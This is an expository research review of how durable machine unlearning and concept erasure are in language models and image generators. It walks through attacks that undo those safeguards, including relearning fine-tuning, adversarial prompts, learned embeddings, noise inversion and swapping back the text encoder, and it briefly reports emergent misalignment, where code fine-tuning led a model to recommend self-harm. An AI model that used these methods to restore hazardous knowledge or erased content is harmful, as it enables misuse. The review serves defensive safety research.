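Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning can be robust if it only trains the model to give the right outputs. They pretrained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the control's almost perfectly in both languages, so judging by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the control, learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

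The bilingual model's weights therefore still contained something that did not show in its outputs. A possible remedy is to unlearn as usual and then train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. This kind of imitation is called distillation, and companies already use it to make models that are cheaper to run. The remedy worked with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and in some cases the new network relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

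The drawback is the cost of training a network from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the new network starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the undamaged model. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning, but the copy needs more training to recover its useful abilities. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably in suppressing Korean. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55.

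At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The larger saving is in sorting the data, because retraining requires the developer to find all the unwanted material in the pretraining data, whereas UNDO needs labels for only 0.01% of that data. A company that was going to distil its model anyway would pay little extra for the added resistance.

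Lee and colleagues ran these tests themselves, using attacks of up to 500 steps at several learning rates and keeping the most successful result. They also ran them on two rival defences, sharpness-aware unlearning and RepNoise, which both deteriorated considerably under the longer attacks. This agrees with the rapid losses in Fan and colleagues' own figures and with Qi and colleagues' findings on RepNoise.

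The results for UNDO are weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used it to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and then attacked the model in seven ways. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between general ability and resistance. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but the evidence that UNDO can match retraining comes from very small models and from skills that are fairly easy to separate, such as Korean and English, which use different scripts. Hazardous virology is probably harder to isolate because it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

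Distillation also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones. A better teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, and the network trained to imitate it resisted relearning better than the one trained to imitate the RMU model.

### Unlearning in the minor components

UNDO damages the whole network because nobody knows which weights hold the unwanted knowledge. Xiao and colleagues looked instead for changes that later training is slow to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on text from the forget set and used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along those directions,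 and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Much more of the change along the minor directions survived.

Their explanation uses a simplified, linear model of training. After $T$ steps of an attack, the share of the change along direction $k$ that the attacker has reversed is approximately

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. By this formula everything comes back eventually. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that, along minor directions, the gradients from different examples tend to cancel out, so that even a long attack would not rebuild them reliably. The analysis assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

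Minor component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss depends only on what remains. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU, MLP Breaking and CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these.

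| Method | After unlearning | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination kept accuracy after the attack close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point, a much better trade-off than TAR's. But MCU contributed little on its own. It lowered accuracy after the attack by less than one point when added to plain RMU, and made a difference of 5.6 to 7.2 points only when combined with CIR. If dominant directions were the main reason RMU is fragile, keeping them out of the loss should have helped more.

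The team ran these tests itself, using Deeb and Roger's attack. TAR's developers had tested it against 26 attacks before its release, yet variations they had not tried still defeated it, so success against one kind of attack is encouraging but far from conclusive.

There is also reason to think a stronger attack exists. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions with fine-tuning on raw text about the same subject. The paper's method divides the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Each stage is meant to add a separate means of suppression, so that an attacker cannot undo them all at once.

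With RMU, this created a one-way barrier. An attacker who trained the model on B recovered C but not A, while one who had A could recover more of the rest. A developer might therefore want to unlearn the most dangerous material first. Switching to raw text weakened the barrier, raising the attacker's accuracy on the better-protected parts by a further 10% on average, compared with 5% for ordinary RMU.

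Other recent work changes the training objective or the optimiser. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, train a small network to tell toxic from harmless text, word by word, using the language model's activations. They train the language model to make the two indistinguishable to that network. In tests on models with at most about two billion weights, they report better resistance than rival methods when an attacker fine-tunes on ten toxic examples or a thousand harmless ones. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep existing losses but change the optimiser, so that each step treats a weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling its entries separately. They report that this reduces recovery under relearning attacks, so the developer's choice of optimiser may matter as well as the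 attacker's.

All these attacks are cheap. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attacks by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $200, and at that rate 500 steps would cost about $10. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. None of the defences for public weights described here has results on a model with more than 13 billion weights.

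### When the company runs the training

A company that sells fine-tuning could rerun unlearning after each customer's training, as Li and colleagues suggest, but repeating the whole procedure every time would be costly. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces K-FADE, which produces a change to the weights that the company can store and reuse.

K-FADE starts from a limit on side effects. If $\delta$ is a small change to the weights, the resulting change in the model's predictions on the retain set is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$. The matrix $G$ describes how sensitive those predictions are to changes in the weights, including changes to several weights at once. Among all the changes with equally large side effects, the one that does most to raise the model's loss on the forget set is

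$$\delta \propto G^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}.$$

For a language model, $G$ is far too large to write down, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it with smaller matrices. This lets them replace many small steps with a few large ones, each of which accounts for the whole retain set.

Fine-tuning still weakens the unlearning. But when McKinney and colleagues added the stored change to the fine-tuned weights, it often suppressed the unwanted material again, and did so more effectively than stored changes from other unlearning methods. The company only has to add the stored change, without recalculating gradients or $G$.

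McKinney and colleagues give no formal guarantee that this will work. The stored change was right for the original weights, so it may fit less well the further a customer's training moves them. It may also fail to remove hazardous knowledge that the customer's own data added. It does not help a developer who publishes the weights, because an attacker would have no reason to add the change back.

A company can also intervene during fine-tuning. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) addresses emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model to write code with security flaws, it may also start to answer unrelated questions harmfully, for example by recommending self-harm, even though the training data contain only code.

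The researchers first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and compared its activations with those of the original. They broke the difference down into directions and read the texts that scored highest or lowest on each one. Some directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. They then fine-tuned the original model again, this time removing those directions from its activations throughout the training:

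$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \sum_k \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $h$ is an activation and the $v_k$ are the unwanted directions, chosen as unit vectors at right angles to one another. The same step blocks gradients along those directions, so the model has to learn the coding task without using them. After training, the model runs without this step. Sparse autoencoders could also find the directions, but they worked less well on this task.

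Harmful answers became about ten times rarer, falling eighteenfold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Reduced learning doesn't fully explain the drop, because models trained on fewer examples gave more harmful answers at the same level of skill on the coding task, and removing random directions helped less than removing the ones the researchers chose.

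This is the most direct evidence that removing a concept can protect a model more widely. The researchers removed a few directions while training the model on code, and it then behaved better on general questions outside that training. However, the harmful behaviour it resisted was a side effect of the training, which nobody had intended to make the model harmful. An attacker with the weights controls the training and can skip the removal step. The finished model contains no lasting block, and the experiment gives no reason to think it has lost the concepts, since the removal only kept it from using them while it learned the task.

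A company that controls the training might still have a customer who uploads harmful answers instead of flawed code, a case kh4dien and colleagues did not test. Their other two tasks were multiple-choice exercises with misleading cues, such as a link between gender and profession. On some of these, accuracy rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, but on one the method failed because the researchers could not separate two related grammatical concepts. They also warn that a model may learn to bypass the blocked directions, or learn another unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block.

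In a comment on their post, a reader called Kei pointed out that researchers working on "persona vectors" had obtained similar results by doing the opposite, adding the unwanted directions during training. When the direction is already supplied, training doesn't have to teach the model to produce it. If both approaches work, the benefit may come from removing the pressure to strengthen the concept during training, even if the model still has the concept.

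## Erased concepts in image generators

Stable Diffusion and similar image generators create pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers compress each picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, mix random noise into it, and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

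The prompt steers this process. A text encoder converts the words into vectors, which reach the network through its cross-attention layers. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the program exaggerates that pull:

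$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly noisy latent at step $t$, and $s$ is a constant, often 7.5.

### Changing what the words do

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that Gandikota and colleagues used on Van Gogh's style and on nudity, reverses the pull. It trains a copy of the network so that, when the prompt names the unwanted concept, the copy predicts

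$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original network and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The target is the original network's prediction without a prompt, minus a multiple of the concept's direction. After training, the words "Van Gogh" push the picture away from Van Gogh. The developer needs no pictures for this, only the name of the concept, because the original network supplies the targets.

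UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which an overlapping team published in 2024, involves no training. It edits the cross-attention matrices that convert word vectors into instructions for the picture. For each such matrix, with original value $W_0$, it solves

$$\min_W \sum_{i\in\text{erase}} \lVert Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in\text{keep}} \lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum makes each unwanted word $c_i$ act like a harmless substitute $c_i^*$, and the second leaves other words as they were. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes a single calculation.

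Both methods change how the network responds to certain words, but neither directly trains it to lose the ability to draw what those words describe, which it learned from its training pictures. Stability AI avoided this problem for explicit images in Stable Diffusion 2.0 by leaving them out of the training data.

### Finding other words

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) exploited this gap in an early attack, described in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They searched for a new input embedding, a vector to use in place of a word's usual one, and adjusted it until the erased model could draw the concept shown in some sample pictures. The attacker needs the model's weights for this search but does not change them.

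A successful search is weaker evidence that the concept survived than it may seem, because the learned vector can itself carry information about the concept. People use the same technique, textual inversion, to teach a generator something it has never seen, such as their own dog, from a few photographs. Similarly, an optimised string may contain answers for a language model.

Developers responded by training models against such attacks. AdvUnlearn (2024) repeatedly searches for an adversarial prompt that brings the concept back, then trains the text encoder to suppress the concept under that prompt too. STEREO (2025) alternates between erasing the concept further and searching for embeddings like those of Pham and colleagues.

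In *VISUALERASE*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven attacks on many of these models and on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows some results as the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk (UDA), a search that uses the model's weights. The "no text" test and the last row are discussed below.

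| Model | Van Gogh: plain prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | No text | Nudity: plain prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 96.0 | 60.0 | 76.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 3.5 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 2.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| UCE | – | – | – | – | 0.0 | 7.7 | 14.8 | 41.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 49.3 | 44.9 |
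| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against adversarial prompts helps against adversarial prompts. Adversarial prompts recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 32% of attempts, but from AdvUnlearn in only 2% and from STEREO in none. AdvUnlearn's protection did not extend to learned embeddings, which recovered the style in 44% of attempts, far more often than from ESD. STEREO, whose training included learned embeddings, resisted both attacks.

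The nudity figures depend heavily on the classifier. In an earlier comparison, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, used NudeNet, a common nudity detector. Adversarial prompts succeeded 76% of the time against ESD, 23% against AdvUnlearn and 25% against STEREO. They later noticed that NudeNet often flags pictures that are censored or not explicit. The figures in the table come from a stricter judge, which lowers the success rate against ESD from 76% to 5.6%. The order of the methods changes little, but most images counted as recovered nudity in the earlier comparison were probably not explicit.

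The learned-embedding attack on nudity succeeded in only 3.5% of attempts even against the original model, which can draw nudity. Its failure against STEREO is therefore weak evidence of what STEREO removed.

Training against attacks also made pictures match ordinary prompts less closely. On the nudity task, the score for this match fell from 26.6 for the original model to 25.3 for STEREO and 24.1 for AdvUnlearn. ESD scored 25.6.

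### Leaving the words out

The attacks described so far all go through the text input, which is where most erasure methods intervene. Xiang and colleagues designed TINA to bypass the text input. They take a picture that contains the erased concept and work backwards to find the noise that the erased model would turn into that picture with an empty prompt. Then they give the model that noise and check whether the concept appears.

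Working backwards is possible because a common way of running the model, called DDIM, involves no further randomness after the initial noise. Each step towards the noise obeys

$$z_t = C_1 z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on the step. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to put the known $z_{t-1}$ into the network instead, but without a prompt the errors build up and the concept gets lost. TINA starts from the shortcut's answer and adjusts $z_t$ 25 times to bring the two sides closer together.

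Erasure had achieved little by this test. TINA brought back Van Gogh's style in 70% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 44% against STEREO. For the tench, a fish, it succeeded in 72% of attempts against STEREO, compared with 2% for adversarial prompts. Xiang and colleagues wrote that this proved the visual knowledge was still in the models.

Recovering an erased concept with TINA does not prove that the network still retains it. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, ran TINA on a network with random weights, which had never learned anything. The attack still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. This can happen because the noise has as many numbers as the latent picture, so it can carry the picture itself.

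TINA+ corrects this in two ways. It skips the first tenth of the backward path by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. It also penalises paths that no real diffusion process would follow. As noise accumulates, the squared length of the latent should be close to

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent, $D$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the picture disappears. In the random network, the latent shrank far below this length instead. With the penalty, TINA+ recovered neither concept from the random network in 50 attempts each.

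The results for erased models hardly changed. TINA+ still found Van Gogh's style in 68% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 46% against STEREO, compared with 76% for the original model. On nudity, it succeeded slightly more often against both erased models than against the original, as the table shows. Against a STEREO model that had erased celebrities, five kinds of adversarial prompt never produced a recognisable face, but TINA+ did so in 94% of attempts for Taylor Swift, 64% for Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk. On PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, TINA+ recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 attempts after ESD had erased them.

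A random network is still too weak a control because it cannot draw anything, whereas an erased model can draw faces, paintings and fish in general. People routinely use this kind of inversion to edit their own photographs, which were not in the model's training data. A network trained without any images of Taylor Swift might therefore also redraw a given photograph of her. To rule this out, researchers would need a model trained without the concept, or at least a comparison with faces that could not have been in the training data. Without either control, TINA+ shows that erased models can still draw such pictures when given the right noise, but not how much information they retain about the particular person or style.

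AdvUnlearn's training changes the text encoder, which is a simpler reason to expect the visual knowledge to survive. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, deliberately train only the text encoder, until a second network can no longer distinguish prompts that contain the concept from matching harmless ones. This takes seconds and leaves the image network unchanged, so that network must still contain everything it learned about the concept. Anyone with the weights could put the original text encoder back.

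VisualErase, the last method in the table, tries to close the text-free route. Xiang and colleagues pair each picture containing the concept with an edited copy without it. A Van Gogh becomes a realistic scene, a celebrity's face becomes a stranger's, and a naked person gets clothes. They add noise to the first picture and train the model to remove it in such a way that the second picture emerges. The required prediction is

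$$\epsilon^{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t^{\text{original}} - \alpha_t z^{\text{edited}}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. They train this prediction both with the prompt and with an empty one. Training with the prompt alone left TINA+ successful in 66% of attempts to recover Van Gogh's style. Training with the empty prompt alone reduced that to 2%, and doing both reduced it to zero. For Taylor Swift, 6% remained.

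This suppression is strong, but a model that turns partly noisy Van Gogh paintings into realistic scenes still retains information about his work. It must somehow distinguish his paintings from other pictures to convert them, much as a language model that always ranks the correct answer last must identify that answer. Nothing would lead a generator that had never seen his paintings to convert them. The main experiments also do not test whether the suppression survives further training.

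The text-free attack is of limited use to someone who wants to misuse a model, because it needs a picture of the forbidden content and returns roughly the same picture. Fine-tuning is a more practical threat. People who download image generators often fine-tune them anyway, to add a favourite character or a company's products.

### Training on other pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how such ordinary fine-tuning affects erased models. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on other concepts from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities from a model, they fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often, in per cent, models treated with four of the methods produced the erased content. The unsafe content consists of self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

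| Method | Celebrities: before | After | Objects: before | After | Unsafe content: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the best evidence in this section that erased knowledge survives in the weights. The fine-tuning pictures left out the erased celebrities, so the model could not have relearned Andrew Garfield's face, for example, from photographs of other actors. Yet with ESD, a face detector recognised the right person in 95% of the pictures generated after fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, which regained accuracy on forgotten pictures after training on the retained ones.

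Suriyakumar and colleagues call this concept resurgence and describe the fine-tuning data as unrelated. The individual concepts are unrelated, but they come from the same domain. Portraits of other celebrities resemble the erased portraits in composition, and training on them also links names to faces. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen after fine-tuning on, say, landscapes.

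They also found that an erased concept can return when the model is prompted for something else. After fine-tuning, one model with cars erased drew a car when prompted for an airplane. ESD, UCE, MACE and a fourth method, SDD, each had this problem on at least one object task. A developer who checks only prompts that name the erased object would miss this problem.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain resurgence. In that model, some of the erased concept always returns if fine-tuning updates overlap at all with the directions that erasure suppressed. It returns more strongly along directions where a small gradient can move the weights a long way. Real generators are not linear, so the analysis is better evidence for this general explanation than for the claim that the concept always returns.

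Fine-tuning had almost no effect on UCE, even though it is the simplest of the four methods. UCE had left 64.9% of unsafe content in place, so fine-tuning had little to undo there. The celebrity and object results are more impressive, but they do not mean that UCE removed more than ESD did. On nudity, the text-free test succeeded against UCE about as often as against the original model. UCE may only have redirected the words, in a way that training on other words does not disturb.

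### Four pictures of a dog

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested fine-tuning that is less related to the erased concept. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used DreamBooth, a popular way of adding a subject to a generator, to teach the model to draw a particular dog. This took four photographs and 200 training steps. When guns had been erased with ESD, the share of gun prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24% after the fine-tuning.

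They also propose a defence called SHACE, which limits where erasure can change the network. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which process the input in parallel. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on various harmless subjects and measured how much the output of each head changed. For the directions of a head's output, they used

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^\top U\rVert_F^2}{r},$$

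where the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions of its output before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means that the directions stayed the same. They combined this with a measure of how much the strength of the output changed, ranked the heads, and froze the 30 most stable ones while erasing guns.

They reason that fine-tuning preserves and reuses the stable heads, so erasure stored there would be easy to undo. In support, they report that after erasure and then fine-tuning, the outputs of these heads are closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads are. But heads that change little under any training would also end up closer to the original, even if fine-tuning restored nothing. For language models, Xiao and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, putting unlearning in the directions that later training changes least.

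The important test is therefore the ablation, in which Li and colleagues varied which heads they froze. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a gun before and after the dog training. UDA and P4D are automated searches for adversarial prompts.

| Method | Plain prompts | UDA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 47 → 24 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 20 → 22 |
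| SHACE, no frozen heads | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 | 6 → 34 |
| SHACE, 30 random heads | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 | 2 → 8 |
| SHACE, 30 least stable heads | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 | 0 → 10 |
| SHACE, 30 most stable heads | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 8 |

Freezing some heads helps a great deal, since guns came back in 34% of pictures without it. For plain prompts, however, the choice of which heads to freeze made no visible difference. The rate was 4% when Li and colleagues froze random heads or the least stable ones, and 6% when they froze the most stable. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so the gap between 4% and 6% is probably one picture.

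The choice of heads made a difference only under UDA, not under P4D. UDA's final success rate was 16% with the most stable heads, 42% with random heads and 38% with the least stable. Most of that gap existed before the dog training, after which the rate rose by 6 points with the most stable heads, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable. Choosing stable heads therefore seems to improve the initial erasure more than its durability.

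Some of SHACE's resistance to adversarial prompts comes from blending several phrasings of the concept with example pictures during training, a technique from *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), rather than from freezing heads. When Li and colleagues left out the blending but kept the stable heads frozen, UDA succeeded 36% of the time before the dog training and 38% after it. When they added frozen heads to ESD, the success rate for plain prompts after the dog training fell from 24% to 10%, but UDA still succeeded 45% of the time.

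P4D's success rate against ESD fell from 47% to 24% after the dog training, even though guns had become easier to produce with plain prompts. Against FMN, another erasure method, P4D succeeded only 10% of the time after the training, while plain prompts succeeded 30% of the time. An attacker can always use plain prompts, so an adversarial search that succeeds less often than they do has failed. A low P4D success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety for both SHACE and the competing methods.

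SHACE may also have had an advantage in the test, because a dog was one of the five subjects Li and colleagues used to find the stable heads, along with a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower. Their additional experiments largely answer this objection. Guns appeared in 4% of pictures after they taught the model a person or a vase instead, and also after they used two fine-tuning methods not used to choose the heads. Extending the dog training to 600 steps raised the rate to only 8%.

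The results for the other concepts are more mixed. After DreamBooth training, SHACE let through nudity in 6% of attempts with plain prompts and 26% with UDA, compared with 50% and 91% for ESD. These rates overstate how much explicit content came back, because they come from NudeNet and Li and colleagues count bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. UCE's nudity rate with plain prompts rose from 28% to 54%, although fine-tuning had barely affected UCE in the earlier celebrity and object tests. For Van Gogh's style, UCE stayed at 2% with plain prompts, while SHACE rose from 0% to 4%.

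### Training on the erased concept itself

Someone who wants a model to generate guns again can train it on pictures of guns instead of dogs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other erasure methods offer any general guarantee against this. SHACE's good results therefore concern accidental recovery, which matters to a developer whose customers mean no harm, but they do not show how SHACE would perform against a deliberate attack.

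Li and colleagues also compared SHACE with ResAlign, a 2025 defence whose training accounts for simulated fine-tuning, but again they tested fine-tuning only on unrelated subjects. ResAlign was arguably more durable on nudity, because UDA's success rate against it stayed at 38% after DreamBooth training, while the rate against SHACE rose from 14% to 26%. SHACE still had the lower final rate because its erasure was stronger to begin with. On guns, ResAlign had both the larger increase and the higher final rate, with UDA's success against it rising from 36% to 56%.

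*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models: Preventing Relearning Unlearned Concepts* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses deliberate attacks. Meta-unlearning aims to stop a model from relearning removed concepts, so a test on pictures of a dog would not be enough to show whether it works. Li and colleagues cite the method but do not include it in their comparison.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, did test targeted fine-tuning. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training step. One trains the whole image network in the ordinary way on safe pictures. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, minimising

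$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first term makes the network worse at removing noise from pictures of the unwanted concept. The second pushes the network's activations on those pictures towards random noise, an idea Abdalla and colleagues took from Rosati and colleagues' work on language models. IMMA, an earlier defence by Zheng and Yeh (2024), instead simulates the attacker's training, much as TAR does.

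Abdalla and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style, none of which was meant to show a cat, and then asking for a cat in that style. The ESD model had regained the style by step 100. The IMMA model produced only noise throughout, but it had also become worse at drawing and learning harmless things. The GIFT model produced nothing in Van Gogh's style until about step 600, after which it began to reproduce its training pictures instead of drawing a cat.

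This partial failure matters more for some concepts than for others. A forger wants new pictures in the artist's style and has little use for copies of pictures they already have. Abdalla and colleagues report that the GIFT model produced noisy or failed pictures when they trained it on explicit images. They found similar resistance across ten artists, and a test with LoRA gave the same result as DreamBooth.

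Abdalla and colleagues conclude only that an attacker can train an ESD model about as easily as an ordinary one, which is still a security problem. ESD's quick recovery in this experiment is not evidence that the style was still in its weights, because twenty pictures might also teach Van Gogh's style to a generator that had never seen it, and the experiment did not include such a model.

GIFT needs a harder test. For each artist, Abdalla and colleagues generated 40 pictures from similar prompts, built the defence with half of them and attacked with the other half. A real attacker could use scans of paintings, or different training settings. RepNoise, which inspired GIFT's second term, had also looked strong until Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on it. GIFT also protects against only one concept at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues warn that more sophisticated fine-tuning may get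 around it.

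## Models trained without the unwanted data

Most of the experiments on image generators did not include a control model retrained without the unwanted data. Several teams working on language and protein models have trained such a control, along with an otherwise identical model trained on that data as well. Comparing the two shows how much the filtering removed. Researchers can also apply unlearning to the second model to compare suppressed knowledge with knowledge that was never learned.

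Training a model without the unwanted data is the strongest test of the hope that attackers cannot extract what a model does not contain, because it comes closest to keeping the concept out of the model. It is also the most expensive test, so the models are small by current standards.

### A model that never read the virology

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest language models made for this purpose. Each model has 6.9 billion weights. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material.

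The team filtered this data in two stages. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, to extract technical terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous topics, which Li and colleagues had collected as a forget set. The first stage kept documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. In the second, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

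For the strong filter, they skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. For the weak filter, they used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens. They replaced the discarded text with other text, so every model trained on the same amount. The table shows the models' scores before any attack, in per cent. The two biology columns use the harder versions of WMDP-Bio that the team made to limit guessing, and the last column averages MMLU with three tests of language and common sense.

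| Model | WMDP-Bio, reduced set | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models do about as well as blind guessing. But the unfiltered model did not know much virology either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. Filtering therefore lowered scores by only 8 to 12 points, and the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

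In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text from the hazardous papers. This text was nearly ideal for an attacker because some of the WMDP-Bio questions were based on those papers. They report that the filtered models resisted attack more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist up to 10,000 steps of this attack, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites the same experiment as evidence that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. Both descriptions would fit a score that rises slowly and ends near the unfiltered model's. The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so that number is not a measured limit. The published curves also average four runs, but Qi and colleagues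 showed that an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that filtering and suppression differ in kind. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking, which they had applied to the unfiltered model, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Training on unrelated text can undo suppression, as it did with Zephyr, but it can't supply virology that a model never learned.

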